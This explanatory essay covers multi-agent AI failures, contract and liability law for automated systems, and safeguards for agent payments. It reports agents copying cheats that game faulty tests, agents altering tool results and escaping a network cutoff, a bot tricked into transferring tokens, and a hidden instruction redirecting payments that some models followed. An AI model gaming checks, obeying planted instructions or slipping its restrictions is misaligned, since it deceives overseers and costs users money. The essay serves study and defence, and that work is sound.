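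### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The word "accepted" may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show a method that works. Both seem to play a part, because changing only the label on the same code changed how often agents copied it, yet most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic label marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still used it.

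Warnings from teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents used an unlabelled cheat, but 82% used one that the system had already accepted. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, while a note in the record beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, though restarting has its own risks, as Lobstar Wilde's forgotten balance showed.

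### Spread through networks of 256 agents

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could cheat or not. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid did not decide which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first round. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But 11% of 191 agents is about 21, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the first cheaters in an average network must have started without seeing the planted cheat.

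In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although none had seen anyone cheat. Part of the apparent contagion may therefore come from agents learning that honest work fails. In the network experiment, a third of the agents (3,055) worked on a second problem and none of them cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

The evidence on warnings is better, because Vaid chose which networks received them. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

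The total of 20,111 agents overstates their variety, because about 80% of them used gpt-5.6-luna and Vaid counted an agent again in each round of the multi-round experiments. Counting each place in the teams and networks from those experiments only once reduces the total to about 12,400.

The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents using small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat. Vaid notes that in that study's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

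### What carries over to social platforms

A launch bot's public reply with a link to a finished token resembles Vaid's "accepted" label, because every agent reading the thread can see that the system granted a certain kind of request. If such replies affect agents on a feed as the label did in the experiments, one successful abuse could lead to more, and agents might still learn what to try from a publicly refused request that stays visible. An operator could reduce this risk by removing the request or keeping the bot's replies private, though private replies would also make abuse harder for outsiders to spot.

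Warnings may not work as well on Moltbook. Vaid's came from a teammate working on the same problem, but a warning on Moltbook comes from a stranger and could itself be an attempt at manipulation. An operator can avoid this by putting the warning in the agent's own instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas they had designed to pass from agent to agent, and found that a short warning of this kind stopped nearly all the spread. Harmful ideas also spread less than harmless ones. When an idea had to pass through one agent to reach the others, it usually failed at the second step.

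The last finding applies to ideas that spread only if each agent adopts them and chooses to pass them on. A misunderstanding can still travel easily along a chain, because the next bot only has to treat a mistaken token request as an ordinary order. A warning about self-spreading ideas would probably not have stopped Clanker from launching PARADOX.

Vaid's agents also broke an explicit rule, on a task where they could not pass every test honestly. Clanker was under no similar pressure and broke no rule when it launched what Aether asked for. The experiments are therefore more relevant to agents that copy a theft or a way around a spending limit than to bots that trigger each other while following their instructions.

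Neither study measured real payments on an open feed. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email and command lines but describe no wallets, and Vaid's agents only wrote code. Other researchers have come closer without using real money. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) connected an OpenClaw agent to the payment service Stripe in test mode, and Olieslagers and colleagues used simulated shops. A realistic experiment on X could cost strangers their savings. Researchers could instead run token-launching bots on a private feed with a test blockchain, whose tokens have no value. That would show how often one bot's post sets off another's transaction, but not how traders hoping for a profit would change what the bots see.

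## What the law says when automated systems make the deal

Experiments can show which agent's message made another misbehave, but courts have to decide who bears the loss. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a version of that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), before anyone had built a bot like Clanker. Two companies' software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate in the middle of the night, with nobody watching. Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding.

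### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It also placed most of the standing offers, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, so the program lost access to the outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The warnings that should have reported the fault were switched off.

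Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether they could afford to buy back what they owed at current prices. By the night of 19 April, so few offers remained that those prices were very high. The software flagged both customers as about to default and placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

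The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote the software, had foreseen that it would fail if there were too few orders to work from. He had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software did not check whether customers could pay, so it spent roughly 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf.

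At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine decided the rates were highly abnormal. With strong encouragement from Pulsar, it cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this statement for it to become part of their contract.

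### What did the programmer know?

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. The law seldom lets people out of a contract because they misjudged the deal. The court discussed an English case from 1871, *Smith v Hughes*, in which a racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample, believing they were old when they were new. A seller who knows the buyer has made that mistake may say nothing. But if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats, the seller can't hold the buyer to it.

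Singapore law has two versions of this rule. Under the common law, a party can escape the contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules based on fairness, can help if the other party only should have known, but that party must also have behaved unconscionably.

Neither version fits easily when no person on either side knew a contract was being made. The majority first held that there was still a contract, because both sides had chosen to be bound by whatever their programs did within their programmed limits, and neither had reserved a right to review the result.

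On the question of knowledge, the majority looked to the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The program could only do what he had written it to do. The majority then asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. His knowledge mattered up to the moment of the trade, so the court could have held it against him if he had discovered Quoine's fault on 18 April and left the program running to profit from it.

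Boonen had not done this. He had added the fallback mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm in unusual markets. He had also lowered the price from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

The majority also found that the customers had not been mistaken about any term. Software acting for them had offered to buy at the best available price and had done so. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, a mistake similar to the trainer's belief about the oats. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them.

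### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that the customers' mistake was not about a term of the contract and relied on equity instead. He argued that under the majority's test, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen this particular accident or had believed that every trade at his price would be a mistake. That test leaves out the state of the market when the parties made the deal, which judges usually consider first.

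Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. The answer here was easy because B2C2 had recognised a breakdown as soon as it saw the trades. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think that using one meant accepting whatever it did when a system failed.

The majority thought it artificial to imagine a conversation that the parties had chosen not to have. The parties had agreed to trade without a last look at the terms, and the majority thought a court should not add one afterwards. This protects anyone who has already relied on a trade. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted. Mance replied that a court applying equity can refuse to cancel a deal if cancelling it would hurt an innocent later buyer, and that B2C2 had not argued that anyone would be hurt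 here.

Mance's approach seems fairer between these two companies. The majority's is more predictable, but it can disadvantage careful programmers. Boonen escaped blame partly because he had not thought in detail about how a trade at his price might come about, and a programmer who had would have been easier to accuse of knowing.

### When nobody wrote the output

The majority's reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own". Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical posts can get different replies.

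The main difficulty is that no person chose the model's reply. That would be true even if an operator removed the randomness and the model gave the same reply every time. Boonen chose the number 10 himself, but nobody chose the name Luminous before Aether's software produced it.

It is also hard to say who counts as the programmer. For Aether, it could be Martin, who set up the bot; naaate, who wrote the request; or the company that trained the language model. Of these, only naaate knew a launch was about to happen, but didn't know what the token would be.

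Two parts of the judgment might keep the test usable. The majority said that a programmer need only have known of a type of mistake, without foreseeing its details. It also counted what the person running a program learned after writing it. A court could therefore ask whether an operator knew that a bot which obeys strangers would sometimes carry out orders no one meant to give, and kept running it anyway. That would extend *Quoine*, which decided nothing about language models.

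The dissent's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require a programmer. It works only if a reasonable observer could tell from the circumstances that something had gone wrong, as with a price 250 times too high or Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens to someone who had asked for 4 SOL. An observer couldn't easily spot an accidental token launch, because a new token has no earlier price to compare and the launch looks the same as a deliberate one.

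### Statutes that tie people to their software

Legislatures have settled the basic question of whether software can make a contract. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for states to enact. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia. The act's term for software that deals on someone's behalf is "electronic agent".

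Under the Massachusetts General Court's version, *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by freely doing something that they know, or have reason to know, will make the agent complete the transaction.

This second rule distinguishes between two of the requests described earlier. Someone who tags Clanker with a name and a ticker has every reason to know that a launch will follow. The person who asked bot A for a good name for a lighthouse token did not have reason to know this, so the rule would not make the launch that person's contract. The first rule is less useful for a chain of bots because it assumes that each bot is already the agent of a known party.

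The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2024) addresses this problem for both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute a system's actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

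An optional article limits the rule by preventing the other party from relying on an action that the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the person did not expect it.

This article might have reversed the result in *Quoine*, depending on when the other party must have had this knowledge, which the article doesn't specify. B2C2 knew nothing when its software made the trades, but by 6:15 the next morning, before it insisted on keeping the bitcoin, it knew that something had broken. If knowledge at that later point counts, the article comes close to Mance's view.

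The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024), and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the text without a vote that December (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). In May 2026, UNCITRAL listed it among six texts on electronic commerce whose provisions it was compiling for a review (UNCITRAL, 2026).

California's *AB 316*, approved in October 2025, deals with harm instead of contracts. It created *Civil Code § 1714.46* (2025), which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

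Despite its ban, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still allows defendants to argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. It also creates no new right to sue, so a person who lost money must still prove an ordinary legal claim.

The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, mentions self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and home security. The statute is most useful in those settings, where there is often one obvious company to sue. In a chain of bots, each operator can give up the autonomy defence and still blame the next operator.

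### Why agency law fits poorly

Agency law has long governed the relationship between a principal and the agent who acts for them, such as a seller and an estate agent. It also covers *sub-agents*, whom an agent appoints to do part of the job. A chain of bots is only partly like a chain of sub-agents.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines the rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, which includes companies and governments but not software. The principal must also agree that the agent will act for them, and the agent must agree to do so. A bot can't give legal consent, and the "electronic agents" in the American statutes are not agents under the Restatement. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a source of ideas for governing AI and does not claim that it applies directly.

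Under sub-agency rules, an agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

If Aether and Clanker had been people, naaate's request would have counted as consent to LUM, and no one would have consented to the thirteen tokens that followed. But Aether is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so it could not have been responsible to anyone. Clanker might not have counted as a sub-agent anyway, because under the Restatement someone in its position may simply be a service provider, like a printer who takes orders from any customer.

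A principal's liability for an agent often depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if such rules were applied by analogy, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt prefers to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. By that standard, giving a bot a wallet and no spending limit would increase an operator's exposure to liability.

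### Three ways to make someone pay

A person who has lost money can instead try to sue an operator for the operator's own conduct. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out the main possibilities under American law. Their analysis relies partly on hypothetical cases because few companies were using LLM-based agents widely at the time.

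One possible basis for liability is negligence in choosing or supervising an agent. Employers can be liable for hiring someone without reasonable checks or for failing to supervise them, and courts could apply similar rules to people who use bots. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian expect an agent that orders building materials for a public library to need more supervision than one that books a holiday. If one bot selects another, they think a claim of poor supervision would fit better than a claim of poor selection, because no person chose the second bot.

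Under product liability law, a manufacturer is normally liable for harm caused by a defect in its product's design, manufacture or warnings, even without proof that it was careless. A bot that lets any account launch unlimited tokens could have a defective design, and a service that opens wallets without telling the account holders could have defective warnings. But courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service, and service providers are usually liable only for negligence. People who lost money on a token may also struggle to recover it, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, whether the claim is for product liability or negligence.

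The last possibility is that an operator broke a promise to its users, which is how Quoine lost. B2C2 had to show only that Quoine had called filled orders irreversible and then reversed them, not that the exchange was careless or its software defective. This kind of claim is simple for customers who accepted an operator's terms but largely unavailable to everyone else. Bankr's promise to reimburse the owners of the 14 wallets breached on 19 May 2026 gave them something more definite to rely on than DRB's holders had after the theft two weeks earlier.

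### Can there be harm with no faulty part?

Some harms may come from how agents interact, even when each agent works as its operator intended. Gabison and Xian argue that responsibility becomes unclear when decisions emerge from agents' collective behaviour. The loop between Aether and Clanker is an example, because it depended on the reply rates of both bots, and either one could have passed a test on its own.

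This complicates each part of a normal lawsuit. Product liability requires a defect, and negligence requires something a particular defendant should have done differently. The person suing must also show *proximate cause*, meaning that the defendant's conduct was connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. One person's act is hard to identify as the cause of PARADOX after about 71 posts between two bots.

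Courts have ways to assign liability when the cause of harm is hard to trace. Gabison and Xian suggest that a judge might infer carelessness from the harm itself if a system is too opaque to examine. A court might also treat groups of interacting agents as a risky activity and make their operators pay regardless of fault. If it can't tell how much each defendant contributed to the harm, it may impose *joint and several liability*, which allows the injured person to recover the full amount from any of them.

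The choice of liability rule matters most when one wrongdoer has disappeared. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a court assigns 60% of the blame for a $35,000 loss to an anonymous attacker and 40% to a bot's operator. If each pays only its own share, the owner of the money recovers just the operator's $14,000. Under joint and several liability, the operator owes the full $35,000 and has to pursue the attacker for the other $21,000.

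Gabison and Xian recommend that the companies involved agree in advance on how to divide liability. That may work for businesses that deliberately connect their systems, but on a public feed, two bots can interact without either operator knowing that the other exists. The paper also set aside systems of a hundred or more agents as unlikely to come into wide use soon, but Moltbook, which is far larger, opened less than a year later.

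There is a good case that operators are at fault. Every bot has an operator who chose to connect it to other people's posts and could have tested it, limited it or kept it away from money. Kolt cites several scholars who hold a version of this view. One group argues that at least one person or organisation should answer for every uncompensated direct harm an AI agent causes. Another argues that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

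*Quoine* supports this reply. Although the majority found that the trading programs had acted as their makers intended, the exchange had forgotten to update a program after changing its passwords, was running without its warnings, and spent bitcoin that its customers didn't own. Anyone who says that a harm emerged from an interaction should first have looked for ordinary faults like these.

The reply assumes that the operator made the connection, but Bankr, not xAI, connected Grok to a wallet. It also treats connecting a bot as enough for liability, when negligence normally requires harm that the operator could have foreseen. When building Aether, for example, Martin could hardly have foreseen a loop with a bot that nobody had yet released. Operators who build similar bots now have much less of an excuse, because several such incidents are public.

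### Who could sue over LUM?

In a state that has enacted the uniform act, nobody could cancel the LUM launch merely because two bots had arranged it. This is settled only to the extent that the launch involved a contract. The rest of this analysis is inference, because neither *Quoine* nor the statutes cover cases where one language model's post triggers another bot's transaction.

If UNCITRAL's rule on attribution applied, naaate would probably count as the person who used Aether to launch LUM, although Martin operated the bot. No one was using Aether to launch tokens when it requested the thirteen later ones. A court might attribute those requests to Martin, who couldn't avoid attribution just by saying that they surprised him. But attribution alone doesn't make someone liable to everyone who later buys the token, and the model law leaves its consequences to other rules.

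People who bought LUM near its peak would have a weak claim. The pool that sold it to them was a deterministic program, and they accepted the price it quoted. By the reasoning in *Quoine*, their belief that the token would hold its value was not a mistake about a term of the contract. They could accuse Clanker's developers of negligence for letting a single post launch a token, but buyers could see that a token invented by a bot might become worthless. The failure to limit launches was more clearly careless, but it led to the thirteen later tokens, not to LUM. Whether any of these tokens counted as a security, which would bring duties to investors, is a separate question.

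### Who could sue over the DRB transfer?

The transfer of 3 billion DRB on 4 May 2026 gives stronger grounds for a claim. The most obvious defendant is the attacker, who tricked one bot into ordering another to hand over someone else's property. The reasoning behind UNCITRAL's optional article also supports such a claim, because the attacker knew that nobody at xAI expected the payment. But the article applies only to contracts, and the attacker gave nothing in return for the transfer.

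The argument Bankr could make, that the order came from xAI because it came from Grok's account, looks weak. xAI used Grok to answer questions and had not agreed to let Bankr act for it, so neither UNCITRAL's default rule nor agency law clearly makes the payment xAI's act. Bankr treats a post from an account as an order from the account's owner, but that rule would bind xAI only if xAI had accepted it. The Singapore judges refused to hold even Quoine's registered users to a clause they had not been properly told about, and xAI had never signed up with Bankr.

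A negligence claim against Bankr would have good factual support. Bankr blocked Grok after the March 2025 theft but did not keep the block in place, so it could hardly argue that the second theft was unforeseeable. It could also have prevented the second theft more easily than anyone else.

If California law applied, Bankr could not defend itself by saying that the bots had acted autonomously. AB 316 would still let it blame xAI, as it did when it said publicly that whoever controls Grok's account controls the wallet. A court might partly accept that argument, because xAI left a well-known wallet unwatched for more than a year and let Grok publish payment instructions addressed to a bot that could carry them out. If it did, that would probably reduce what xAI could recover from Bankr without defeating the claim.

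DRB's holders protested, but they would struggle to get a court to hear them. The stolen tokens were not theirs, and they lost money because the market price fell after the attacker sold. They would have to show that Bankr owed a duty of care to everyone who owned the token, and courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. xAI has a better claim but does not seem to have asked for the money.

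## Proposals for keeping someone answerable along the chain

Suing after a loss is slow, and many of the people who lose money through a chain of bots have a weak legal claim or none. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed ways to decide in advance who will answer for each step or to limit beforehand what a step can do. Some of these proposals have not been implemented. Others have running code, and a researcher has already found ways to break some of it.

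### Liability firebreaks

In a long delegation chain, the user at the start can't realistically check an agent several steps away, and each agent's operator can blame the next. Tomašev and colleagues (February 2026) call this an accountability vacuum. They propose a *liability firebreak*, an agreed point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against later agents' failures, or stop and ask the user for renewed authority.

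In the lighthouse example, the obvious place for a firebreak is just before bot B signs the token launch, because nobody can undo that step. B would have to either ask the person who wanted a name whether they also wanted a token or take on the risk itself.

A bot is not a legal person, so B's operator is the one who takes on the risk, and the promise is worth only what the operator can and will pay. An operator might be able to afford this for payments. If the operator charges 1% of each payment and a failed payment loses the whole amount, the fees cover the losses as long as failed payments make up less than 1% of the money sent. The risk of a token launch is harder to price, because the people most likely to lose money are later buyers. The firebreak insures the user who gave the task, so LUM's buyers would have received nothing unless an operator had extended the promise to them.

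Halting works better for launches. No person had given Aether the task of requesting its thirteen tokens, so Clanker would have found nobody whose authority it could renew and would have had to stop. But Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the firebreak they propose, and they do not say how an agent would find the right person to ask.

### A record of who asked whom

The same proposal includes a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. Liability follows the contracts in the chain. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's work fails, A holds B to their agreement and B recovers what it can from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it along with its own result. A then only has to judge whether B checks properly.

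Public posts and the ledger already supply much of this record, but they don't show who authorised each step. For the transfer from Grok's wallet in May 2026, a complete record would contain the stranger's post, Grok's reply and Bankrbot's transaction, but nothing from anyone at xAI. Bankrbot's software would have blocked the payment if it had required an entry from the wallet's owner before signing, whereas a record first checked after the payment can only help settle the dispute.

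An agent should not keep this record itself. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

### Limits outside the model

A chain of agents can empty a wallet even when it is well documented. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can propose any action, but ordinary code outside it checks each proposal against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. This works the same way whether a stranger tricked the model or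 the model made a mistake.

The alternative is to train models to resist manipulation, which the paper accepts is helpful, but it points out that persistent attackers have kept getting past such defences. Adding a second language model as a guard doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can write text that manipulates both. A spending cap avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on interpreting text.

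One way bot operators can apply this idea to wallets is to separate permission to read from permission to spend, so that the agent reading strangers' posts cannot make payments. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that can forbid particular pairs of actions within one session, so an operator could prevent an agent from both reading public posts and spending money in the same session. The system also treats messages from other agents as data and accepts authorisation only from a signed record that the agents can't change. Under that rule, Bankrbot could have learned from Grok's reply what somebody wanted, but the reply could not have authorised the payment. However, the design assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions, and some posts on Moltbook try to plant instructions in an agent's memory for later.

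The wallet can also restrict payments to approved recipients, cap each payment and the daily total, and require fresh confirmation from a person for anything unusual. These limits have to cover every route to the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. It mistakenly exempted one simple network command, which let hidden text in a file make the agent leak secrets. Similarly, if a wallet caps payments ordered in a social media post but not those made through a website, payments through the website could exceed the cap.

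Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent pass on less authority than it holds. If a person lets agent A spend $50 and A lets agent B spend $20, then B can pass on at most $20. This limits the damage any single agent can do, but it doesn't cap total spending. A could give $20 to each of five agents without exceeding its own limit in any one hand-off, and together they could spend $100, so a check at the wallet has to keep a running total.

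In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, but they got out through a shared service for downloading software packages. A sceptic might conclude that capable models will get around any restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that this restriction had a gap, which doesn't prove that restrictions fail in general. That seems right for wallets, since a wallet has far fewer ways out than a research computing cluster. Still, the paper's evidence is mainly an analysis of eleven past attacks and the principles they violated, and it is easier to identify a missing rule after an attack than to write a complete set beforehand.

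A rule may also fail to capture what someone wanted. "Pay people fairly" is harder to enforce than "never pay more than $50", and the paper describes reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to give payment companies proof of what a person authorised. The proof is a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement that software can check. Changing any part of it invalidates the signature.

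AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. If the person is available at the time of purchase, the shopping agent finds tickets and the merchant signs an exact description of the order. The person then sees the order on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what they are buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how they are paying and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a fingerprint of the order, which will no longer match if anyone changes the seats or the price.

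If the person will be away, the agent first repeats back what it thinks they want. The person confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint scan, and signs *open* mandates that set conditions such as a budget. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. When suitable tickets appear, the agent fills in *closed* mandates for that order and signs them with its key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check the order against every condition in the open checkout mandate, and the company supplying the payment details to do the same for the payment. A merchant that is unsure about the request can require the person to come back and confirm it.

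The agent can prove that the person approved certain conditions and authorised it to act on them. The merchant can prove which order it accepted, and both sides keep signed receipts in case of a dispute.

None of this proves that the conditions matched what the person had in mind. Someone has to turn "near the main stage" into something a computer can check, such as a list of seating blocks. If the agent picks the wrong blocks and the person signs without looking closely, every check will pass. A mandate also doesn't show whether the seller delivered. Tomašev and colleagues value AP2 because a mandate's budget limits the possible loss, but they note that AP2 can't hold money back until someone has verified the work, or reclaim it afterwards.

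A more basic gap for chains of bots is that the current AP2 specification doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, though it describes this as possible in principle. The protocol also assumes a merchant and an order, and a tip involves neither. Bots that launch tokens could use the same idea by accepting only signed requests, each for one token and with an expiry time. naaate could then have signed a request for a token of Aether's choosing. LUM would have launched, but the thirteen later tokens would not have, because nobody had signed requests for them.

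Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents this as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Mastercard has contributed a companion system, Verifiable Intent, which lets banks and merchants check for themselves what a user approved. The alliance is still turning both into standards.

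### What Ariel University found

Signatures help only if the surrounding software checks them properly. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (July 2026), Louck, of Ariel University in Israel, reported 33 weaknesses in three systems that let agents find services and pay for them, with 14 in AP2 and the rest in Coral and Fetch.ai's uAgents. They include leaked credentials, software that accepted payment addresses without verifying them, and services that checked who was asking but not what they were allowed to do. These weaknesses don't depend on fooling a language model, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

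Louck found 14 weaknesses in AP2 but demonstrated only one against a running service, and derived the rest from the code. That code was Google's published example for developers, not a working payment network. Three of the weaknesses occur only in the Python version. Eight occur in both the Python and Go versions or in code they share, but a company writing its own software could avoid them. The remaining three come from the specification, which does not enforce some checks on identity, reuse and permitted recipients. These are the most serious for anyone relying on mandates, because a company could follow the specification and still have them.

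Several of the AP2 weaknesses involve software that checks whether an allowance is unspent and marks it as spent in two separate steps. Two requests arriving together can then both succeed. In Louck's tests, two processes running side by side spent the same allowance twice in 30% to 57% of trials, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests. This matters for loops that branch, as Aether's and Clanker's apparently did, because two requests can then arrive at almost the same moment.

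Google's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in open-source software declined the AP2 reports because of the tier they fell into. That looks like a decision about priority rather than a finding that Louck was wrong. The other two developers had not responded when the paper came out.

Louck also built a filter that sits between agents and payment services. It blocked every attack tested in four of the five classes of weakness and let through all 10,000 harmless requests. But 14 of the 33 weaknesses, including six in AP2, arise in places the filter can't inspect. Louck also designed both the filter and the attacks it was tested against, and the paper recommends an independent review.

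In one experiment, the results did depend on the model. Louck hid an instruction in a service's description telling agents to send payments to an attacker's wallet, and tested it on eight models, 180 times each. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large followed the instruction at least 99% of the time. GPT-4o followed it 68% of the time and Llama 3.3 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models never did. Most of these models are now old, but a stranger on a public feed can look for a bot that still runs a cheap model.

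### Deciding who pays

Even a payment that passes every check can leave the user worse off. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The agent has permission, the payment is valid and the airline is honest. The paper argues that existing systems establish whether an agent was allowed to pay and whether the money moved, but not whether the agent did what the user asked or who should bear the loss if it didn't.

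RAILS is a specification for making that decision. Before work starts, the parties sign an obligation stating the task, what the agent must not do, and what evidence will show success. The system collects evidence during the work, including records of any part the agent passes to another. Several checkers, which may be programs, language models or people, give verdicts and list the evidence each relied on. The result assigns fault, estimates the loss and determines whether the payment system releases the money, refunds it or imposes a penalty. It is provisional until any appeal period ends. Any significant payment requires evidence at least as strong as the parties agreed to accept.

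If each hand-off in a chain had its own signed obligation, investigators could find the one where the task changed. If an agent was asked to "suggest a name" and told the next agent to "launch a token", the mismatch would be on record. But operators would have to agree to this beforehand, and Martin and Clanker's developers had no agreement when their bots met. A provisional result is also of little use once a crypto transfer has gone through, so a third party or a program would have to hold the money in escrow. The rule about evidence guarantees the quality of the evidence but not a correct verdict. Both authors work for a company called Evolutionairy AI, and they have published only a design.

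Hua and colleagues have built and tested a narrower scheme called verifiable agent insurance. An operator makes promises that a program can check, such as paying only merchants on a list, and locks up money in a smart contract. Recording software signs a running fingerprint of the agent's actions and sends it to the user, so that nobody can change the record unnoticed. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a bond. The operator then has three days to hand over the full record, which an independent verifier checks. If the agent broke the promise, or the operator fails to produce a matching record, the contract pays the user. Otherwise the operator gets the user's bond.

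For comparison, Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms in mid-2025 generally capped their liability at a year's fees.

On three sets of simulated tasks, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agent software recorded permissions and other security details in a fixed format instead of ordinary sentences. It also wrongly reported violations at a rate of 7.4%. That error rate limits how small the bond can be. If a user filed claims at random on runs where nothing had gone wrong, and won 7.4% of them, the average gain per claim would be

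0.074 × payout − 0.926 × bond,

which is positive whenever the bond is less than about 8% of the payout. A smaller bond would invite people to file claims just to see what they win.

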